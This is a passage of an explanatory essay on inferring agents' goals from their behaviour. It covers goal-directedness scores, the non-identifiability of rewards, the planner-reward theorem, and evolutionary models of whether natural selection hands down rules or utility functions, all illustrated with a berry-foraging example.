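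The forager picks red nine times in ten. The "sugar" goal assigns utility 1 to a sweet berry and 0 to a sour one. At home, the best *β* is ln 9, or about 2.2, because the model then also picks red nine times in ten. The average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Uniform guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.693, so "sugar" scores 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37 nats per pick. A goal that assigns utility 1 to red berries and 0 to green ones gives the same predictions at home and the same score. Over ten picks, nine of them red, the record is about 40 times as probable under either goal, with this *β*, as under uniform guessing.

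| What the forager does | "Sugar" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Picks red nine times in ten at home, where red is always sweet | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Still picks red nine times in ten in the new valley, where colour doesn't predict sweetness | 0 | 0.37 |
| Picks the sweet bush nine times in ten in the new valley | 0.37 | 0 |
| Still picks red nine times in ten in a valley where red is always sour | 0.37 | 0.37 |

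If the forager keeps picking red in the new valley, it gets the sweet berry half the time. No *β* makes "sugar" a better predictor than guessing, so the score falls to 0. Even this score is favourable to "sugar", because the calculation refits *β* in each valley. Someone who fitted *β* at home and used it in the new valley would expect the forager to take the sweet berry nine times in ten. Her predictions would score −0.51, which is worse than guessing. That score is more relevant to a designer, because she has to predict the forager's behaviour before the move.

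In the last row of the table, a forager that reliably gets sour berries scores high for "sugar" because a negative *β* predicts its choices well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure gives high scores to very bad performance as well as very good, because it measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance on a utility function is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

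Uniform guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. With *β* kept at its home value, "seeks red" makes the same predictions in every row as the rule "pick red nine times in ten". A predictive reduction has to beat the list of observed rules, so a high score is necessary but not enough. "Seeks red" predicts more than the rule only in situations the rule doesn't cover, such as when a fence stood in front of the bush.

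The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the wind-up car's. This is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A low score, on the other hand, may just mean that the observer left out the outcome the agent cares about. Someone who recorded only the colour of the berries in the new valley would give a sugar-seeker a score of 0.

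A program can also search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while the wind blows it about. When they took the best policy for the reward and replaced a tenth of its moves with random ones, the actual reward scored 2.4 and the utility function fitted by the search scored 26.1. For the best policies without added randomness, the actual reward scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four. The fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36 as the goal's size changed, because the agent always made for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that counted only those described it better. So the reward that a policy maximises is not always the value that best predicts it, even when the policy is optimal.

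MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that distribution shift is a problem for their score, which covers only the situations the agent actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore get very different scores if that move leads them to different situations. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

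### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means recovering a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so the early methods chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward but does not show that the chosen reward is correct.

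*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards an observer cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. It considers several kinds of agent, including one that errs according to the exponential formula with a known *β*. For that agent, two kinds of change to the reward leave the whole policy unchanged.

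*Potential shaping* adds a bonus for entering some states and takes it back later. It assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where *γ* is the discount factor. If Φ is 5 at the pond and 0 in the meadow, and *γ* is 0.9, walking to the pond adds 4.5. Walking back on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the round trip gains nothing. Staying at the pond loses 0.5 per step, and over an unlimited future those losses also add up to 4.5 after discounting. A forager with this added reward therefore behaves exactly like one without it.

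The other change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a bush has sweet berries half the time. A reward of 1 for sweet and 0 for sour averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 0 for sweet and 1 for sour. If this is the only bush where sweetness varies, you can't tell from the forager's choices which reward it has. Results that never occur can have any reward without affecting the average. At home, "sugar" and "red" assign the same reward to everything that can happen, and differ only on sour red berries and sweet green ones, which never occur there.

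Such ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same policy. It matters when someone wants to use the reward in another environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results differ even slightly in a second environment, data from the first are compatible with any average reward for that action in the second. The proof relies on S′-redistribution, which is possible only if rewards depend on the result of an action as well as on the situation and the action.

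Occasional errors help the observer. If the forager always picked red, the observer would learn only that red is better. Since it picks red nine times in ten, she can also work out how much better, provided that she knows *β*. Errors also help when a judge compares stretches of behaviour. If the judge compares all possible stretches and makes more mistakes when two are close in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. Faultless comparisons give only the order. If there are no sour red berries, neither kind of comparison gives any information about them.

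Watching an agent may also fail to separate its means from its ends. Suppose the forager's energy is related to its picks only through the sugar it eats. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the forager then appears at least as goal-directed towards sugar as towards energy. If it really wants energy, an observer can find this out only by offering it another source of energy, such as nuts.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

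Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not make this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner returns that policy for every reward.

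For a forager that always takes the sweet berry, at least five pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Sweet berries are good | Chooses the best option |
| Sweet berries are bad | Chooses the worst option |
| Nothing matters | Returns this policy for any reward |
| 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

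Most people would say that only the top pair is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not distinguish it from the others. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines of code to produce any of the bottom three pairs, so those pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes little code, so liking sugar and choosing well is about as complex as disliking sugar and choosing badly.

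These proofs assume a computer language in which the operations involved are short, because someone could invent a language that makes any chosen pair short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need the exact size of this effect, including details such as its being stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone seems unlikely to contain the answer.

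The theorem still leaves room for predicting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action, and all five pairs in the table predict the same actions. An observer who has only a partial record of the forager's behaviour and prefers short programs might well guess that it will take the sweet berry in the next valley too. But she can't tell whether it likes sugar or hates it and always chooses wrongly.

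That difference matters to anyone who wants to help the forager or improve its planning. A sugar-lover with a better planner would go on eating sweet berries, while a sugar-hater would stop. The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that if any reward is possible, then whatever policy a helper follows on the agent's behalf, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible. (Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one.)

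### Assumptions and interventions

People often agree in their judgements of one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The exponential error model is one such assumption, and it excludes the sugar-hater if *β* has to be positive.

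A false assumption about how people err can be worse than none. The exponential model treats mistakes as random, so if a person makes the same mistake every day, the model counts it as a preference. Some researchers therefore infer particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, together with the preferences. This works better if the list of biases is right, but the values someone infers from a set of heuristics then depend partly on her theory of error.

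Changing the environment can also narrow the set, and the forager's move to a new valley is the simplest case. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that trade reward against randomness in their choices, which leads to the same exponential form. They propose resolving the ambiguity by observing the agent with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

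The pond example shows why a second discount factor helps. With a discount of 0.9, the bonus of 4.5 for arriving and the penalty of 5 for leaving cancel, because 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Suppose hawks make the future less certain, so the forager now discounts by 0.5. The discounted penalty falls to 2.5, which makes a round trip worth 2. Only a forager with the hidden bonus will then start walking to the pond.

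Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing an agent in more environments does not solve the problem they raise. A forager that hates sugar but always acts against its own preferences behaves like a competent sugar-lover in every valley. Changing the environment can show whether a forager is seeking sugar or the colour red, but determining whether it loves or hates sugar requires an assumption about how its planner turns values into actions, or evidence from inside the agent.

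### What competence in many situations implies

We can learn more about an agent from its behaviour if it does well at many different tasks than if it follows a single rule in a single environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) argues that the behaviour of such a general agent reveals a *world model*, an internal basis for predicting what will follow from its actions. Robson's evolutionary argument for utility functions relies on a similar demand for generality, because it requires a rule of choice that is optimal under every distribution of outcomes.

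An agent's choices can reveal its model of the world. Suppose a forager competently pursues any goal it is given. Someone tells it to pick ten berries from a particular bush, and rewards it for correctly choosing in advance between "at least three will be sweet" and "fewer than three will be sweet". The forager will choose whichever it thinks is more likely. By repeating this with thresholds of four, five and six, an observer can work out how sweet the forager thinks the bush's berries are, without looking inside its head. The observer could not learn this from a forager that can only pick red berries.

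A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the thesis to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to random environments. The strength of the thesis depends on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. In that last sense, an agent can have a world model without consulting anything like a map before it acts.

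A world model predicts what will happen, but it doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse, as a value does. The forager that will take on any goal it is given has shown that it knows how sweet the bush is, but not that it wants sweet berries, because its goals come from whoever instructs it. Evidence of a world model can still help someone infer an agent's values, because it limits the beliefs they can attribute to the agent when explaining its choices.

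Even then, there is a theoretical limit to what anyone could predict from behavioural data alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives this limit as bounds on the agent's behaviour in a new environment, given its past behaviour.

The forager shows how such a limit can arise even when its goal is known. Suppose an observer is certain that it wants sugar, and somebody paints the green bushes at home red and the red ones green. If the forager believes that redness makes berries sweet, it will go to the bushes that are now red. If it believes that sweet berries grow on one kind of bush, and it can recognise that kind by its leaves, it will go to the same bushes as before. Everything it did before the painting fits both beliefs, so the observer can't predict which bushes it will choose.

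## Does natural selection hand down rules or goals?

Natural selection can hand down a rule, such as "pick red", or a goal, such as sweet food. Which does better depends largely on how long the environment stays the same. If red berries have been the sweet ones for ten thousand generations, foragers born with the rule eat well even if they don't like sugar. If the colour of the sweet berries changes every few generations, the rule fails before selection can replace it, and foragers that like sugar and can learn where to find it leave more descendants.

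### Evolution as principal, the individual as agent

Economists describe this choice with a model they also use for firms. In a *principal–agent problem*, the owner of a firm (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily business than she does. She can't watch every decision, so she writes a contract that rewards him for profit and leaves the decisions to him. In the biological version, evolution is the principal and the individual is the agent. Fat is nourishing, so individuals with a taste for it left more descendants and the taste spread, but only the individual knows where the nuts are this year.

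Robson and Robalino apply the model to a forager that divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. If the chance of finding each food in each place has stayed the same for long enough, selection can fix the whole timetable, leaving the individual nothing to decide. If those chances are new, selection has not had time to produce the right timetable. It then favours an inherited utility function that scores each diet by the rate at which it produces offspring, along with the motivation to maximise that utility.

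Suppose a forager's number of offspring depends on how many complete meals it gets, where a meal is one berry and one nut. In an hour it can find either 6 berries or 3 nuts. The best timetable for a nine-hour day is three hours of berries and six of nuts, which gives 18 meals. Then a drought halves the supply of berries. A forager that keeps to the old timetable finds 9 berries and 18 nuts, enough for 9 meals. A forager that wants complete meals and notices the drought spends half the day on each food and gets 13.5. Before the drought, both foragers did equally well, so wanting meals was no advantage, and it was a disadvantage if planning uses energy.

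### Robson's theorem

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models any unfamiliar choice as a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payouts the player doesn't know. The individual can pull many times. Each pull brings some rate of consumption, which produces offspring at some rate.

Robson showed that a simple rule of thumb achieves the best possible result, provided it uses the right utilities. The individual tries the levers in turn and keeps a running total of how much more utility one has given than the other. Once the lead passes a fixed threshold, they stay with the leading lever for good. The rule involves no beliefs about probabilities.

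For example, suppose a sour berry is worth 0 offspring, a bland one 0.4 and a sweet one 1, in some small unit. One bush always has bland berries, and the other has sweet ones half the time and sour ones otherwise. After 100 tries of each, the second bush will be ahead by about 10 units, and a forager whose utilities match these values will settle on it. A forager that gave bland berries a utility of 0.6 would find the second bush about 10 units behind and wrongly settle on the first.

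The theorem's converse also holds, so any rule that leads to the best choice for every distribution of payouts must have this same utility function implicit in it. In the berry example, one bush might always be bland while the other is sweet with probability *p*. The second bush is the best choice whenever *p* is above 0.4, and the first is best whenever *p* is below 0.4. A rule that gets every such pair right must switch at exactly 0.4, so an observer who offered the forager these pairs could work out the utility of a bland berry from the switching point, however the rule works inside.

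The theorem depends on the word "all". If the second bush were only ever sweet 10% or 90% of the time, any utility between 0.1 and 0.9 for a bland berry would give the right choices. So would the rule "leave a bush that is mostly sour", which doesn't assign bland berries a utility at all. No animal has faced every possible distribution, and the narrower the range of conditions in its past, the less the theorem implies about its utilities.

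Even for an animal that had, the converse would establish only a descriptive reduction. Robson (2001) says in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that the utility function is necessary only in a "revealed preference sense", which amounts to the same thing.

He also argues from economy. Natural selection could specify the better option for every pair of foods, or give each food a utility and let the individual compare them. With 100 foods, there are 4,950 pairs but only 100 utilities. The ability to compare utilities takes extra resources, but because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of foods, handing down utilities should eventually take fewer resources overall.

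### Why animals want food and sex rather than offspring

A goal of having offspring would give an individual little to learn from, although it would seem to be the simplest goal for natural selection to hand down, since selection favours whatever produces offspring. An individual with this goal could treat food and sex as means to it and learn by experience which foods and mates work best, but it has so few offspring that one lifetime provides very little of this experience.

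Robson and Robalino illustrate the difficulty with two options. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has the probabilities reversed and averages 4/3. An individual that cares only about offspring and doesn't know which option is better tries each once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They tie with probability 4/9, and half of the ties go to A. The individual therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and its expected number of offspring is

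2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9.

An individual born with a preference for A always chooses it and expects 5/3, or 15/9. This is an advantage of about 7% per generation over an individual that experiments, so if two family lines start at the same size, the one with the preference is about twice as large after ten generations. Individuals with the inherited preference rely on the experience of all their ancestors instead of their own.

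This holds only while A remains the better option. If A and B swapped places at random from one generation to the next, a line with a fixed preference for A would multiply by 5/3 in half of the generations and by 4/3 in the others, which is equivalent in the long run to about 1.49 per generation. The experimenters would still multiply by 14/9, or about 1.56, and would take over. An inherited want depends on a stable link between the thing wanted and reproduction, just as an inherited rule depends on a stable link between a cue and an action. The link between sugar and nourishment, for example, has lasted far longer than the link between any particular bush and sweetness.

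Robson compares such an individual to the chess program Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the pieces and positions it found there. Analysing many complete games can show how much a rook usually contributes to winning, and a program with that number can value a rook without calculating all the way to checkmate. Food and sex correspond to rooks in this comparison, since an individual can value them without working out how they will affect its reproduction.

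### How inherited wants depart from fitness

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a different reason for wants such as hunger. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as eating something, and succeeds if it survives to reproduce. It estimates the chance of success either way from what it observes. If its estimates were flawless, the best utility function would value success alone. But individuals misjudge evidence, and an added utility *y* for eating can make up for the error. The individual then eats if

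*y* + estimated chance of success if it eats > estimated chance if it doesn't.

Suppose the forager's true chance of success is 70% with the food and 65% without it, but it estimates its chance with the food at 60%. It would refuse the food if it cared only about success, but with any *y* above 0.05 it eats.

The added utility should make up only for what the individual fails to understand. Selection need not make courtship enjoyable for an animal that enjoys sex and knows how courtship leads to it. The size of the individual's errors matters only in close decisions, because a small change in utility does not alter the others. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that correcting the beliefs would be far harder than correcting the utilities. Mutations can easily make some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, but giving a brain inborn knowledge of vitamin A would take a vast number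 of coordinated changes.

Their model also explains some odd preferences. Suppose a hunter can judge this year's game fairly reliably, but not whether food will stay plentiful, because famine can follow many good years. Selection should then favour a hunter who relies on his own judgement about whether to hunt but is reluctant to leave food that is already in front of him. A utility of 2 for eating a steak and −3 for leaving one uneaten would produce this behaviour. He will pass up a hunt if its dangers outweigh 2 units, but it takes at least 5 units to keep him from a steak in front of him. His utility function therefore has to include what he could have eaten as well as what he eats.

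In Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the individual makes no errors of reasoning but lacks information that its ancestors' survival reflects. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, a utility equal to offspring plus a term that depends on the action leads to the best choice in the light of both sources of information. For instance, let the number of offspring fall with the square of the distance between the fat a forager eats and the ideal amount. The forager's own observations suggest 40 grams, and ancestral experience would raise the best estimate by 10. If the forager maximises

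−(*x* − 40)² + 20*x*,

where *x* is the amount it eats, it eats 50 grams. By its own estimate, it is sacrificing offspring for the sake of fat. Given everything its ancestors' experience adds, it is eating the right amount.

This makes it harder to say what the forager's goal is. Its choices serve fitness, but given its beliefs, a utility function that mentioned only offspring would describe it wrongly. And if its surroundings change so that 40 grams really is best, the extra term will still make it eat 50.

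Individuals may also want things that don't satisfy them. People who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, yet Californians are no happier than other Americans. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) attribute such mistakes to two limits on the brain. Feelings can be only so strong, so utilities lie between fixed bounds, say 0 and 1. Individuals also can't reliably tell apart two options with very close utilities.

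If an individual's utilities run from 0 to 1 and it can't distinguish utilities less than 0.02 apart, spreading them evenly over fitness levels from 0 to 100 means it can't detect differences in fitness smaller than 2. Once its early choices have narrowed the likely range to between 40 and 60, spreading the whole scale over those 20 points lets it detect differences of 0.4. Selection therefore favours utilities that adjust to circumstances. But suppose a better early choice would have led to a range between 60 and 80. After the adjustment, a fitness of 70 in that range would feel no better than a fitness of 50 in the lower one. An individual that foresaw this would see little reason to make the better choice, so one that wrongly expects the better choice to make it happier leaves more descendants. Anyone writing down that individual's values has to choose between the utilities that predict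 its choices and those that describe how it feels afterwards.

### Risks that everyone shares

All these models still give the individual an expected utility to maximise. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection can favour preferences that don't fit expected utility, because selection depends on whether individuals face a risk separately or all together.

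Okasha's *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011) illustrates the difference between individual and shared risk with two types of animal. The safe type always has 5 offspring, and the risky type has 9 or 1 with equal probability. If each risky animal faces its own gamble, such as meeting a predator, a large population of them averages 5 offspring, and neither type outgrows the other. If the weather determines the outcome for all of them at once, the risky type multiplies by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad ones. Over five good years and five bad ones, it multiplies by 9⁵, or about 59,000, while the safe type multiplies by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

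With both kinds of risk present, selection favours the type with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*s*) log *r*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of a state of the environment, such as a wet year, and *r*(*s*) is the type's average number of offspring in that state. Robson compared a gamble in which everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1 with a gamble in which each individual separately has 8.5 or 1. The formula gives log 3 for the shared gamble and log 4.75 for the separate one, so selection favours the separate one. Yet from a single individual's point of view, the shared gamble offers the same odds and a better prize. No utility function that rises with an individual's own number of offspring can rank the separate gamble higher.

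Alan Grafen and Philip Curry found a way to restore expected utility. As Okasha explains, an individual will make the choices selection favours if its utility is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. In a population with equal numbers of Okasha's two types and a shared risk, the average is 7 offspring in a good year and 3 in a bad one. The risky type's relative output is 9/7 or 1/3, which averages 0.81, and the safe type's is 5/7 or 5/3, which averages 1.19. An individual that maximises its expected relative output therefore plays safe, which is the choice selection favours.

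Redefining the outcomes makes the utility function work again, much as adding the last berry to the state did for the Markov reward. Okasha doubts that selection could produce an animal with that utility function, because it would have to keep track of how everyone else was doing. He thinks it quite plausible that evolution produces violations of expected utility, and notes that rats violate the independence axiom in roughly the way people do. He leaves open whether shared risk explains the particular violations found in experiments.

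Economists still dispute how general the effect is. Robson and Robalino report that in a continuous-time model, it disappears if birth and death rates don't depend on age and generally returns if they do. They also describe experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which people treated risks they shared with others in the laboratory differently from risks that were theirs alone.

### The case for rules

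John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) as executors of adaptations. On this view, an animal runs the mechanisms that raised its ancestors' fitness rather than trying to maximise its own, whether or not those mechanisms still help. A moth that flies at a lamp is executing an adaptation that no longer suits its surroundings.

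The claim that animals execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness is about the objective that shaped them, and by itself it doesn't settle whether they inherit rules or goals. A liking for sugar is also an adaptation, and a forager that plans its day around sugar is executing that adaptation. Advocates of goals agree that animals don't pursue fitness, since they set out to explain why animals pursue food and sex instead.

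Tooby and Cosmides make the stronger case for rules when they claim that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms. They argue that if two problems have different best solutions, a general method will handle each one worse than a method made for it. Choosing fruit and choosing a mate are such problems. An animal that ate a good berry last week has good reason to eat the one next to it, but it has no reason to mate with a sibling, however good the sibling's qualities. Specialised rules also save time and computation. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that people often decide well using very few cues.

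Foraging animals provide some of the clearest examples. Biologists can calculate how long an animal should stay at one bush before moving on. Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the walk to the next bush takes two minutes. Staying three minutes brings 24 berries in five minutes, counting the walk, or 4.8 a minute. Staying two minutes brings 4.5 a minute, and staying four brings about 4.7. The best policy is to leave when the next minute would bring less than 4.8, the average for the whole trip. This is the *marginal value theorem*, which Eric Charnov published in 1976.

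An animal new to the area can't know that average. But John McNamara and Alasdair Houston showed in 1985 that the animal can learn it by following a simple rule of thumb, and that this rule is optimal on average in the long run.

In an experiment that Robson describes, John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor (1978) gave great tits a real two-armed bandit. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which side was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. Reaching the maximum can require a very complicated strategy, and the last few per cent may benefit a bird too little for selection to produce one.

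A rule that does well overall can still lead to choices no maximiser would make. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, explain some bad decisions by animals as side effects of such rules, which natural selection favours for their effect on reproductive success.

For example, suppose a forager judges bushes by sweetness, size of berry and nearness, each with a score from 1 to 3, and a bush's real worth is the sum of its scores. The forager doesn't add. It picks whichever bush is better on more of the three counts and guesses if they tie. If all scores are equally likely, this finds the better bush in 94% of the pairs where one is better, and all the mistakes come from guessing. Now offer it three bushes in pairs:

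| Bush | Sweetness | Size | Nearness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| East | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| South | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The forager picks east over north, south over east, and north over south. These choices are intransitive, so no utility function over bushes fits them, but they do the forager no harm because the three bushes are equally good. Selection can't remove an inconsistency that has no effect on reproduction. If the scores ran from 1 to 10, the forager would sometimes make harmful mistakes by following the same rule. Whether selection removed the rule would then depend on how often those mistakes occurred and how harmful the drawbacks of a better rule were.

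Some intransitive choices may even maximise fitness. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), the same three biologists modelled animals whose current options affect what they can expect later. An option an animal doesn't take today can therefore serve as insurance against bad luck. If two foods will both still be there tomorrow, choosing between them is a different problem from choosing between one of them and a third, so the choices can form a cycle.

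### Vromen's critique and what survives it

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen defends specialised rules against Robson's argument for goals. He objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit or ever competed with automata whose every choice was inborn.

Vromen also argues that the model assumes more intelligence than Robson acknowledges, because keeping a running total over a long series of trials takes a good memory. He proposes that an animal without one could follow a rule of staying with an option if the last experience was satisfying and switching if it wasn't. Suppose one bush gives a sweet berry 70% of the time and another 40%. The animal leaves the better bush after 30% of its visits and the worse one after 60%, so it spends two thirds of its time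 at the better bush and finds a sweet berry 60% of the time. It would get 70% if it always stayed at the better bush, so having the right utilities isn't enough. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why intelligence helps an animal that already has utilities, but not why the animal has them.

Robson's argument from economy has a similar gap. He counts the resources needed to assign utilities to foods but treats the ability to compare them as requiring a single fixed amount. Vromen replies that the brain must make a new comparison each time the individual chooses, and that growing and maintaining such a brain also takes energy. He also sees no reason why inborn behaviour should require a separate instruction for every pair of foods. A rule such as "eat the sweetest thing you can see" covers all 4,950 pairs.

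Vromen mainly objects that Robson considers only two kinds of creature, the automaton and the flexible maximiser. A set of inborn rules can be flexible too if each applies only in certain conditions, as with "if it is dry, go to the river bushes; otherwise, go to the hill". Vromen cites Cosmides' finding that people who do badly at an abstract logic problem do much better when the same problem is about catching someone who breaks a social contract. She took this as evidence of a specialised mechanism. In a mind made of such mechanisms, desires may be among the outputs. A person might come to want a particular food because several mechanisms have responded to its smell, his hunger and what his companions are eating, and the desire could change when any of these did.

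Robson's mathematics still holds despite these objections. Vromen grants that using economic theory to test economic assumptions isn't circular, and that a general problem-solver could be worth having despite its disadvantages if novelty were massive. Robson and Vromen disagree partly about whether our ancestors mostly faced new problems or the same ones repeatedly. The theorem describes what follows if they faced enough new ones, but it can't establish that they did. Since fully inborn behaviour can satisfy the theorem's conclusion, it also doesn't show how animals that choose well do so.

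Many biologists make the descriptive claim that individuals act as if they were maximising *inclusive fitness*, which also counts effects on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. On this account, a forager should give up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more, because half of three is more than one. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) reviews attempts to prove the general claim and finds that the results hold only under restrictive conditions. One condition is that individuals' effects on each other's fitness simply add up, which fails if, say, two sisters can drive off a hawk together but neither can alone. Paternotte thinks it unlikely that all evolved individuals maximise one general function.

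### What can the genome specify?

Genes can hand down a utility function only if they can specify what it refers to. Alex Turner, an AI researcher and one of the originators of shard theory, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that they often can't. His example is the fear of death. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and nobody could have predicted where in the brain it would form. Genes that evolved long before the child was born can't contain an instruction to connect fear to that place. Turner compares the task to finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, which is hard even for researchers who can inspect every connection.

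Genes can more easily attach a response to a signal whose source is fixed in advance, such as the nerves that lead from the tongue. On this view, a forager can inherit a liking for sweet tastes but not for sugar as a substance, let alone for having grandchildren. It acquires any wider goals by learning what leads to those tastes. One of Rayo and Robson's examples fits this account. People seem to find the smell of mates with compatible immune systems pleasant, though nobody is born with a concept of an immune system. Genes can't attach a liking to immune compatibility directly, but they can attach one to a smell that indicates it.

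The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this picture leaves too much to learning. He cited *twin studies*, which compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some attitude than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the difference to genes. The simplest method doubles the difference between the two correlations to estimate heritability, the share of variation that genetic differences account for. Correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins therefore imply a heritability of 40%. Twin studies have found substantial heritability for many attitudes, including political and religious ones. Miller added that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise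 with age, although one might expect accumulated experience to make genes matter less.

Heritability, however, doesn't show how genes have their effect. Shard theory assumes that genes build the brain's reward system, and people whose reward systems differ will learn different values even from similar experiences. Someone born with a stronger reaction to disgusting smells might grow up with stricter views about purity, although no gene refers to purity. Rising heritability also fits this account, because adults choose their own company and surroundings, so small inborn differences in taste can lead them to very different experiences.

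Twin studies also measure only differences between people. If everyone inherited the same fear of death, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no variation for genes to explain. Turner's argument therefore doesn't depend on whether heritability is high or low. The studies do count against the view that upbringing alone determines values, but Turner's argument doesn't require that view.

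Evidence about how genes lead to values has to come from studying how the values develop. Newly hatched ducklings follow the first large moving thing they see, learn what it looks like and then stay close to it. Their genes specify a crude cue and a time to learn, and their experience determines what they follow. In nature this is almost always their mother, whom they learn to recognise among other ducks and seek out when she is hidden. A duckling that first sees a person follows the person instead.

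## What happens when simulated agents inherit both behaviours and goals?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution to test whether humans inherited rules or goals, but they can simulate agents that inherit both a set of rules and a goal. The agents reproduce with random mutations, and the researchers check many generations later which still works. This method is called *evolutionary reinforcement learning* because each agent also learns by trial and error during its life, with rewards determined by its inherited goal.

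### Two inherited networks

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They gave each agent two small neural networks, which use adjustable numbers called weights to compute outputs from inputs. The *action network* takes in what the agent perceives, along with its health and energy, and produces a move. The *evaluation network* takes in the same information and rates the agent's situation with a single number. Each agent inherits the initial weights of both networks.

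Only the action network changes during the agent's life. After each move, the agent compares its new rating with the previous one. Learning makes that move more likely in that situation if the rating has risen, and less likely if it has fallen. Suppose a forager is born with an action network that moves it about at random and an evaluation network that gives a high rating to having plenty of energy. When it happens to eat a berry, its energy and its rating go up, and it becomes more likely to step towards berries. Its offspring inherit the weights it was born with, apart from mutations, but not what it learned.

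The evaluation network works as a goal because experience never corrects it. Each reward is the change in the network's rating, so the rewards over a whole life add up to the last rating minus the first. An agent that maximised this total would care only about its rating at the end of its life. But these agents learn from one step at a time, so they come to favour moves that raise the rating immediately.

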